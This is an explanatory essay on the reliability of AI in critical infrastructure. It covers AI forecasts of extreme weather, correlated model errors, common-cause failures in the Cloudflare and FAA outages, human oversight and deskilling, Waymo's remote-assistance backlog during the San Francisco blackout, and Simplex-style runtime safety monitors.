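Whether AI weather models can predict very rare events matters to grids and flood services, even those that use no AI of their own. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model. A "gray swan" is an event that is possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. The team created gray swans by deleting strong storms from FourCastNet's 1979–2015 training data. They trained 25 models, five on each of five versions of the data, and tested them on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018–2023, whose central pressures fell below 970 hPa.

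| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| A quarter of the data removed at random, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms removed worldwide | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| The same storms removed from one ocean basin only | Much better than with worldwide removal; many storms fall well below 970 hPa |

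All the models were about equally accurate on ordinary weather. When the researchers started a forecast with the storm already stronger than anything in the reduced data, the model predicted it would weaken and gave "no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". This controlled experiment produced hidden fragility, because the usual scores could not show which models would fail. The last row is more encouraging, because it suggests a model can apply what it learned about strong storms in one ocean to another.

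FourCastNet is an older model, and real training data do include Category 5 storms. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examined actual records, including 162,751 heat records in 2020. It counted each grid square separately, so one heatwave can account for many records. Most of the AI models beat the European physics-based model on average temperature, but all of them did worse than it on records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin over the old record, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near that record.

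That result is partly due to these models giving single forecasts. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a scoring method designed to compare such models fairly, and found that AI forecasts were more informative in most settings, even at record levels. An operator with data on enough past extremes might therefore be able to learn a correction for forecasts that are consistently too weak.

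Newer models that forecast a range of outcomes do better, but not on everything. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, studied 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the European physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based system stayed within 10% of the reference. A power company using FGN could send its crews to the right coast but underestimate the damage. Wind force on a pylon rises with the square of wind speed, so a forecast 10% too low understates the force by 19%. The study covered only storms that occurred, so it can't show how often the models predict storms that never form.

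Wessel and colleagues found that AI had an advantage over a physics-based system in forecasting record heat, but its size depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Two standard reconstructions of 2022's weather contained about 623,000 and 796,000 local heat records, and only 317,000 appeared in both. The AI's lead mostly disappeared when the forecasts were checked against one of them. The lead held against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, but 50–52% of station records were hotter than anything in the AI's range of forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based system. These misses are far more frequent than in the study's main results, which matters to operators because their equipment is exposed to local weather. Extreme rain matters most to flood services, and Wessel and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI can forecast rain more extreme than any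 in the historical record.

Operators can't always run such tests themselves. Zhang told Physics World that large technology companies are developing some of the newest models and haven't made them public. A utility that buys forecasts from one of these companies can still archive them and compare them with readings from its own weather stations after each severe storm.

### What a simulated test cannot show

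A million simulated emergencies without a failure put an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, but only in the simulator. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would defeat the real system, further runs can't raise the operator's confidence above 99%. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, when cheap computing had made huge numbers of test runs possible. The remaining doubt is about the test equipment and whatever decides which outputs count as correct.

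A simulator also includes only the causes of failure that someone thought to add, and it usually models staff as following the manual. Any estimate of how often an emergency will occur has to come from outside data, which are scarce for rare emergencies.

An operator that can't prove a very low failure rate for its AI can add a separate safeguard, so that the AI doesn't have to be as reliable. Suppose a pump controller may send a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and a separate mechanical valve fails to relieve the pressure once in 1,000 attempts. Together they would cause a burst once in 10 million hours. Demonstrating that rate for the AI alone would take more than 3,400 years of running without a failure. Testing the two parts separately would take 3.4 years without a failure for the controller and 3,000 operations without a failure for the valve, which a test bench could complete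 in days. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if whatever causes the controller to fail does not also disable the valve.

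## Shared dependencies and failures that spread

The same caution applies when an operator adds a second AI model to check the first. Two models usually have much more in common than a pump controller and a relief valve, so they are more likely to fail together from a common cause, as a pump and its spare do when the power is cut.

### What a second model adds

Suppose two models are each wrong in 1% of cases, and the service suffers only when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of cases, or 1 in 10,000.

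Reliability engineers allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. It splits each model's failure rate q into a part that hits both models at once, βq, and a part that hits one model alone, (1 − β)q. The chance that both fail is then about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If two models each fail in 1% of cases and a tenth of those failures share a cause (β = 0.1), the shared cause makes both fail in 0.1% of cases. Separate failures coincide in another 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081%. Both models therefore fail together in about 0.108% of cases, or once in 925, which is about eleven times the rate for independent models.

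| Arrangement | All models fail together |
|---|---|
| Two models, no shared causes | 0.010% |
| Two models, β = 1% | 0.020% |
| Two models, β = 10% | 0.108% |
| Three models, β = 10% | 0.100% |
| Two models, β = 5% | 0.059% |
| Two models that each fail half as often, β = 10% | 0.052% |

Adding a third model makes almost no difference, because the shared 0.1% remains no matter how many models the operator buys. Removing half of the shared causes helps far more.

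The formula optimistically assumes that β is the same every day. Suppose one day in 100 is hard to forecast, and each model fails on 60% of hard days and 0.4% of ordinary ones, so its overall failure rate is still about 1%. Even if the models err independently within each kind of day, both will fail on about one day in 280, because their failures are concentrated on the hard days. An operator that compared them only on ordinary days would find no link between their errors and would expect a joint failure once in 62,500 days.

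### How alike the errors of AI models are

There is good evidence that language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined two public collections of test results, covering 349 and 71 models, and measured how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two wrong models choosing at random would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was also high between some models with no publicly stated connection. One model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of questions in one collection, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those.

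An operator that looks for errors by comparing two models' answers gets an alarm only when the answers differ. So with that pair, the comparison would have caught about one in 770 of the cases in which both models were wrong.

The same study found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a second opinion could become less useful as models improve. In the example above, if each model's failure rate halves to 0.5% but β doubles to 20%, the joint failure rate is 0.102%, almost the same as before.

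*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. The official answers to some of these questions may be mistaken, in which case the models would be right. An operator that relied on agreement between models could not tell whether they were right or had all made the same error.

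More recent work looks at whole panels of models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. A standard formula shows how nine votes can be worth so few. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their verdicts reduces error only as much as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. The same list of references includes Josef Chen's 2026 study of a "co-failure ceiling" across 67 frontier models. If every model in a group gets 5% of questions wrong, and they are the same questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time.

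These results come mostly from exam questions, and nobody has published a comparable β for pump controllers or demand forecasts. The weather studies in the previous section suggest a similar pattern, since the single-forecast AI models tended to miss record extremes in the same direction. A different method would probably protect an operator better than another model of the same kind, as the crude "Saturday" forecast showed during the French lockdown.

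Shared models can also do harm when nothing unusual happens. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if firms choosing from the same job applicants all adopt one ranking algorithm, the overall quality of their hires can fall even though the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. When firms rank applicants separately, one may hire a good candidate whom another wrongly passed over, but firms that share an algorithm all make the same mistake.

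Utilities can lose their neighbours' help in a similar way. Suppose five grid operators agree to lend each other up to 100 MW in total. The pool can cover one operator that falls 70 MW short in a cold snap, as in the earlier example. But if all five bought the same forecast and cut their reserves by the same amount, each counting on the other four for help, they are 350 MW short in total in the same hour.

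### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, speeds it up and filters out attacks. One of its products uses machine learning to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program, or bot. In November 2025, a fault in the file that supplies this model brought down much of the network. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

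1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of its underlying tables. They were rolling the change out gradually.
2. One query listed the "features", or traits of a request, that the bot model uses. It did not specify which database to read, so on the updated machines it began to return duplicates.
3. The list normally held about 60 features. It now held more than 200, which was the most that the traffic software would accept. The limit existed because the software set memory aside in advance.
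4. The system built a new file every five minutes and sent it to the entire network.
5. The newer version of the traffic software hit the limit, met an error its code did not handle, and crashed. Visitors got error pages.
6. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people.

Step 6 was a silent failure. Cloudflare says customers on the older software "did not see errors", so a monitor that counted error pages would have missed it.

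An automated test caught the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customer traffic, but engineers needed almost three more hours to stop the bad files. For a while, some database machines produced good files and others produced bad ones, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page also went down, by coincidence, although it runs on another company's equipment. Quick detection was of limited use because the alarm gave engineers little information about the cause.

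The damage also spread to products that don't score bots. This is a cascading failure, in which one part's failure brings down the next. Most customers couldn't log in to their control panels because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had failed. Tools that collect information about errors used so much computing power that they slowed the network further. After engineers restored the file, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel again.

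The failure could have happened even if the model had scored perfectly that morning on a test of how accurately it recognised bots. The model was dangerous because the software ran it on the path of live traffic and had no safe way to continue without it. A spam filter with the same fault would not have stopped any messages if it had been running on copies of them.

ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which used measurements from outside Cloudflare, found that failures were concentrated among services that used bot management, and that some organisations escaped by redirecting visitors to their own servers. The first did so at about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. These organisations lost Cloudflare's bot filtering and, for distant users, much of its speed. After the social network X switched, the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds,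 while the delay from Seattle rose only from 4.1 to 8.3. A delay of a tenth of a second is tolerable for a website but not for some industrial controls, so an operator should measure the delay on its alternative route before it needs that route.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

Services that don't use AI have hidden dependencies too. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for more than four hours, with exceptions such as medical flights. Officials have not linked the failure to AI. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA's new AI planning tool had no connection to the main air traffic control systems.

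The trouble began in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a contractor, L3Harris, was replacing copper wire with fibre. Salina Post's *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026) reports the account that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave to Congress. Technicians tried to install a new router there on 21 October and failed. On 13 November a technician again had difficulty, because of an undiscovered fault in the main fibre line, and "forced it through". This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, which spread across the network. *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026) quotes the transportation secretary's figure of over 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

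L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between new and old routers, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, says it worked as the installer had configured it. The line-fault and incompatibility explanations could both be true, since a line fault could have started a flood that mismatched routers then failed to contain. All three parties have reason to avoid blame, so the exact cause remains uncertain.

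The failure made radar and communications unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights, and controllers reported trouble on primary and backup lines. Airways Magazine's *How the FAA’s Communications Backbone Connects U.S. Air Traffic Control* explains that one network carries voice, radar, weather and flight data. Roda writes in *When nobody checks the work* that the backup communications run on the same network, so the FAA has no independent backup. That is too strong if it includes every way of keeping aircraft apart, because pilots could still talk to each other by radio, and the more than 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed under established procedures. But the backup lines into control centres gave much less protection than the word "backup" implies.

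Bedford said the network "breaks every day" somewhere, and that its redundancy often keeps this from disrupting flights. This proved only that the backups worked against local faults, though people could easily have taken it as proof that they worked in general. The installation record was misleading too. Officials said at least 68 of these routers had been installed without any problem, but by the rule of three, 68 clean installations rule out only failure rates above about 4%. Another router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had also malfunctioned.

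A backup can also fail because it copies the main system's errors. In January 2023 the FAA halted departures when its system for sending safety notices to pilots failed. Staff had accidentally deleted files while synchronising the live database with its backup, according to the preliminary finding quoted by INFORMS (2023), a society for operations research. A guest on the radio station WYSU (2023) said that the backup was reportedly receiving the same bad data. Frequent copying protects against a broken disk, but it also spreads a bad file to the backup within minutes. Keeping an older, unsynchronised copy gives some protection against this.

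Shared dependencies affect how an operator should compare a service with its baseline. Suppose a water company's AI scheduler and the phones that staff would use to run the pumps by hand both depend on one network. If the network fails, the company loses both, so the AI adds no loss in that failure. But the company also can't claim that manual operation makes the AI safe, because both would fail at the same time.

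### AI needs power, and power may need AI

A blackout illustrates the mutual dependence that Pendleton and colleagues warn about. Suppose a grid operator uses a hosted model to plan the order in which it restores power. The job takes six hours with the model and ten without it. The data centre has generators, but the telecoms equipment between it and the control room runs on batteries that last four hours. When the batteries run out, the operator loses the model with a third of the work left. Finishing manually takes another three hours and 20 minutes, even if staff can take over the unfinished plan without a pause.

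Neither company would see this from its own records. The grid operator knows that the model has a backup generator, and the telecoms company knows that its batteries outlast most power cuts. Once somebody has put the two facts together, the operator can fix the problem at little cost by restoring power to the telecoms sites first or keeping a copy of the model in its own control room.

Buying from two AI companies doesn't remove this kind of dependence. ThousandEyes lists both OpenAI and Anthropic among the services that the Cloudflare outage affected. An operator that used one company's model and kept the other's as a backup could have lost both because of a failure at a third company it had no contract with.

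### Mapping dependencies

A dependency map is a record of everything a service needs in order to work. The operator begins with the service outcome, lists what it needs directly, then lists what each of those things needs, and continues until it reaches something it can't trace further. Any item that appears under two supposedly separate parts is a possible common cause. A map for two electricity demand forecasts from different vendors might look like this:

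| Need | Forecast A | Forecast B | Common cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Cloud company 1 | Cloud company 2 | No |
| Weather data | European weather centre | European weather centre | Yes |
| Recent demand | The operator's own meters | The operator's own meters | Yes |
| Network line | Fibre cable 1 | Fibre cable 2, in the same trench | Yes |
| Staff login | Company sign-on system | Company sign-on system | Yes |

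The two forecasts have different vendors and cloud companies, and a purchasing department would normally check nothing else. Each of the other four rows shows a way to lose both forecasts.

The operator should ask what happens if each shared item stops, and what happens if it keeps running but supplies wrong data. The second question is easy to forget. If the meters stop working, both forecasts will probably report an error, but if the meters read 10% low, both forecasts may give the same wrong number.

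Dependency maps go out of date, and they have gaps because vendors may not know, or may not disclose, whom their own suppliers rely on. ThousandEyes recommends monitoring the path that traffic actually takes. This shows whose equipment is responding, but not a login system or a common source of training data. Dependencies also change during emergencies. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations caught in the Cloudflare outage, including whether they had a plan to undo their emergency changes or had let them become permanent.

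### Releasing changes in stages

Both outages began with routine changes. In a staged release, an operator applies a change to a small part of the system, watches for problems, and then extends it step by step, keeping the old version ready to restore.

Cloudflare was already rolling out its database change gradually, but each bad file the change produced went to every machine, because the company considers speed essential against bots that keep changing tactics. A new model, threshold or list of inputs can do as much damage as new software, so operators should stage those too. Staging need not cause much delay. The bad file crashed Cloudflare's newer software on loading, so testing it on a few machines for a minute or so would probably have exposed the problem. The fixes Cloudflare listed include checking its own files as strictly as users' files and adding more switches to turn features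 off across the whole network, but not staging the file.

Rarer faults need longer trials. Suppose an update makes each pump controller fail about once in 50 days. A one-day trial at two stations has only a 4% chance of revealing the fault. For a 95% chance, the company needs about 150 controller-days, such as ten stations for 15 days. This is slow, but updating all 200 of its stations at once would cause about four failures a day.

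Staging a rollout contains the damage only if the first site can't harm the rest. The FAA's contractor installed its routers site by site, but a single site in Arkansas still disrupted most of the country's regional centres. Scripps News' *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026) reported that the FAA then paused new installations.

A trial also can't reveal a fault that appears only under conditions the trial doesn't include. The day before the ground stop, Microsoft's cloud office services went down worldwide for about a day. Roda reports that, according to Microsoft's early explanation, an earlier upgrade had introduced a fault that lay dormant until a later change exposed it. Similarly, an AI forecast introduced in stages between April and September may pass every stage without being tested on a cold day.

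### Failure injection

An operator can switch off part of a system on purpose to see what happens, which engineers call failure injection. Netflix popularised it with a program that shut down its own servers at random during working hours, when staff were there to deal with the consequences.

Operators should test what happens when an AI system stops completely, and also when its answers arrive too late, never change, or are wrong but look normal. Cloudflare's older software would have passed a test that checked only whether it kept running, but setting every bot score to zero in a test would have shown real visitors being turned away.

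A useful test begins with a written prediction, such as "if the forecast freezes, staff will notice within 15 minutes and the tank will stay above five hours' supply". The operator decides in advance when to stop the test, then compares the result with the prediction. If staff take 90 minutes to notice, the operator has found a weakness while conditions are calm.

A power or water company can't copy Netflix directly, because a failed test could flood a street. It can inject faults on a test bench or in a simulation, then try the safer ones on live equipment when demand is low, with staff at the manual controls. The number of possible tests grows quickly when failures are combined, since 40 components have 40 single failures but 780 pairs. The dependency map can show which pairs are more urgent to test, such as two components with a common supplier.

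### The N-1 rule for models and vendors

Grid operators have long followed the N-1 rule, which requires a system with N components in service to withstand the loss of any one of them. They simulate losing each large generator or line in turn and check that the rest can carry the load. They don't need to know how likely each loss is or what might cause it, which makes the rule attractive for AI, where nobody has good estimates of either.

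A system passes the N-1 test if it can lose any one component and still meet demand, but it can be hard to decide what counts as one component. Suppose a town needs 90 million litres of water a day and has three pumping stations that can each supply 50 million. It passes if it loses any one station, because the other two can supply 100 million. If the water company then installs the same AI controller at all three stations, one bad update can stop them all and cut the supply to zero. The shared controller therefore counts as a single component, and the town no longer passes.

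The company could restore the protection by fitting simple float switches that start and stop the pumps when the controller fails. If each station then supplies 35 million litres, the total is 105 million and the town passes again. However, losing one station as well would leave only 70 million.

For AI, the rule means removing each model, vendor, data feed and cloud region from the plan in turn and checking the service outcome each time. The operator should then repeat the exercise with each item supplying wrong data instead of none. In the water example, the float switches help if the controller stops sending commands, but if it wrongly commands all the pumps to stop, the switches help only if they can override it.

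After the first loss, grid operators also adjust generation so that the system could survive another one. Replacing an AI vendor is much slower, because the operator has to give the new model access to data, test it and train staff. If that takes six months, an operator that loses one of its two vendors will have no backup for six months.

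## Human oversight and fallback

If the one remaining vendor's model also fails during those six months, staff have to run the service themselves. Many operators rely on staff in shorter failures too, reasoning that a person can step in and contain any AI failure. This works only if someone notices the failure, has time to act, knows what to do, and can handle every case that needs attention. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 66% of the time. In an emergency, several are likely to fail at once.

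The fallback is the non-AI way of running the service when the AI fails or is withdrawn. It is often worse than the baseline. Before a water company bought its AI, its staff ran the pumps by hand every day. Two years later, some of those staff will have left, and the rest may not have touched the controls for months.

### Noticing the failure

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants, makes the classic argument against relying on a human monitor. A company automates a process because the machine does it better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check that the machine is doing it properly. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge writes that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display where very little happens. Making staff write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy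 numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but someone still has to notice when the alarm stops working.

A good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a water main starts to leak and an AI controller runs the pumps harder to hold the pressure. Staff see normal pressure until the pumps reach full power, and then the pressure collapses. An alarm on the pumps' power use would reveal the leak much earlier.

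Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to an automated output, even when contrary evidence is on the screen. People may miss a problem that the machine did not flag or follow its advice when it is wrong. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid, who had to watch the instruments themselves.

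In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether 27 radiologists would follow wrong suggestions from an AI system. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from the system, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists. Part of the gap in each group is due to help from correct suggestions, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

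Neither experiment reproduces the conditions of a control room. The students were not pilots, and no patient's treatment depended on the test mammograms. On the other hand, about a quarter of the suggestions in the second experiment were wrong, far more than an operator would accept, and rarer errors are probably harder to spot.

### Having enough time

An operator who notices a failure still has to understand it and act before it does damage. Bainbridge reports that staff in manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine hasn't had that time, so they act on very little information.

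The paper draws a practical rule from this. If a process can safely be left for several minutes, staff can shut it down by hand. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. For processes between these extremes, staff can gain time by practising responses until they can carry them out without thinking.

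Sharma and Pursiainen divide oversight of infrastructure in a similar way. They would let AI act alone where people are too slow, such as balancing loads on a grid within milliseconds, if engineers have built in safeguards. During steady operation, a person supervises the AI and can override it. For decisions such as how to restore service after an outage, the AI has to wait for a person's approval, which is safe only if nothing bad happens in the meantime. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits within which the AI may act.

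When staff have to take over from an AI, the operator should compare the time available with their slowest takeovers, not their average. Suppose a pump fault causes flooding after 15 minutes, and in ten drills staff took 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14 and 35 minutes to take control. One drill in ten would have ended in a flood, even though the average was 10.6 minutes.

### Keeping the skill

According to Bainbridge, manual skill deteriorates without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects back and forth. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may overshoot too. Staff usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have less. Bainbridge also reports a concern that early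 automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later staff would never acquire those skills.

The best-known measurement of this effect with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. A trial at the centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the tool.

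Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The comparison was not randomised, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but adjusting for age and sex increases the fall in the odds of finding an adenoma from 27% to 31%. Other differences could remain, because 37% of the records lacked a reason for the examination. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that other factors might have influenced the result. Workload could be one such factor, since the study counted 795 colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 1,382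 afterwards, including 734 with AI, and tired doctors may miss more.

The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger at centres with higher starting rates, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one period will tend to have a lower one in the next. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination barely changed.

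A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
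| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse after the AI than before it. The Norwegian trial compared doctors with their own earlier performance, as the Polish study largely did, but it was planned in advance and followed them for longer. However, its measure ignores small polyps, so it could have missed a decline in finding those. The margin of error for the experienced doctors also includes a fall of about five points. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI did better later, but the study included only six doctors.

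The evidence that AI erodes skill is therefore still thin. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The tool could also be worth using even if it erodes some skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. A hospital that gained that much with the AI on and lost 6 points with it off would come out ahead unless the AI was off for more than 57% of examinations. But a hospital can usually postpone a colonoscopy when its AI is down, whereas a grid operator has to keep running the grid through a cold snap even if its AI fails.

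### Many cases at once

One skilled person can rescue one failing system. The difficulty comes when hundreds of systems need help for the same reason. Suppose 20 remote staff each deal with a request in two minutes. Together they clear 600 an hour. If an emergency produces 2,000 requests an hour, then after one hour

2,000 − 600 = 1,400 requests are waiting

and the last of them waits 1,400 ÷ 600 hours, or 2 hours 20 minutes, even if no more arrive. Delays also build up very early. The queue grows by about 23 requests a minute and staff clear ten a minute, so a request that arrives only 51 seconds into the surge already waits two minutes. To keep up, the company would need 67 staff. On an ordinary day with 300 requests an hour, half of the original 20 would be idle, and a manager looking at those figures might well decide to cut some of them.

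### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

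At a regulator's conference the next month, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, it reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026). Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo notes that ordinary traffic rather than the backlog caused some of these stops.

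*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed it by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline was the backup for a stuck car, and it was overloaded too. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers to the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency.

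The two accounts differ in places. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, but according to fire department records, one car was blocking traffic when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. The city concedes that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, because it keeps its records to run emergency services, not to evaluate taxis.

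Incident reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. This is consistent with a queue, because stopping new requests doesn't clear the ones already waiting. The cars also still had to return to their depots through the same dark junctions. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some of the stalled taxis were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free one car before another could move. If so, each request took longer than two minutes, and the calculation above is too optimistic.

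Outsiders can't run the calculation for that evening because Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how long each one took. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That can be plenty when cars ask for help at different times. Seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

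Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. Reducing requests is usually more effective than hiring. In the example, cutting them by 70% would let the original 20 staff keep up. But cutting requests also removes a human check during an emergency, and how much that matters depends on how good the check was. The Markey report describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

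### A simple controller as the fallback

When people would be too slow or too few, a machine can be the fallback. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex, which lets a complex controller run equipment under the protection of a simple one. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. For an AI that controls pumps, it works like this:

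1. Engineers build a second controller that is simple enough to verify, for example one that starts the pumps when the tank is low and stops them when it is full.
2. They work out the recoverable region, which is every condition from which the simple controller can still keep the tank within safe limits.
3. The AI runs the pumps. A separate monitor, which contains no AI, checks at short intervals whether the tank would still be in the recoverable region after the AI's next command, allowing for the worst likely demand.
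4. If it would, the monitor passes the command on. If not, the monitor disconnects the AI and hands over to the simple controller.
5. The AI gets control back only after the tank has returned well inside the region, and often only after a person has looked at what went wrong.

The engineers have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the simple controller work, but not that the AI is safe. This is feasible because none of those three parts learns from data. The AI can use any method to save electricity within the region. Sharma and Pursiainen note that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report by the international standards bodies, also discusses putting non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls.

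The design has two main weaknesses. First, if the monitor and the AI read the same faulty gauge, both will be wrong. Second, engineers can define the region only if they can say what a safe condition is. Waiting at a junction may be safe for one stopped taxi but not for the ambulance behind it, and no check on a single car would have caught that. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over when they lose contact with remote staff. A network failure could make hundreds do so at once, so the operator also has to test the fallback with the whole fleet using it.

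### Where to set the threshold

The monitor has to switch early enough for the fallback to take effect:

threshold = safe limit + fastest fall × (time between checks + time for the fallback to work) + gauge error

Suppose an AI controls a tank whose level must stay above 2 metres so that firefighters have enough water, and a fallback takes over when the level drops below a set threshold. In the worst case the level falls 2 centimetres a minute. The monitor checks every five minutes and the backup pumps need ten minutes to halt the fall, so the level could drop another 30 centimetres after crossing the threshold. With a gauge error of up to 5 centimetres, the threshold should be 2.35 metres. If the fallback is a member of staff who may take 35 minutes to halt the fall, the threshold should be 2.85 metres, which leaves the AI a smaller range of levels to work within. The AI should regain control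 only at a clearly higher level, such as 3 metres, or control could pass back and forth every few minutes.

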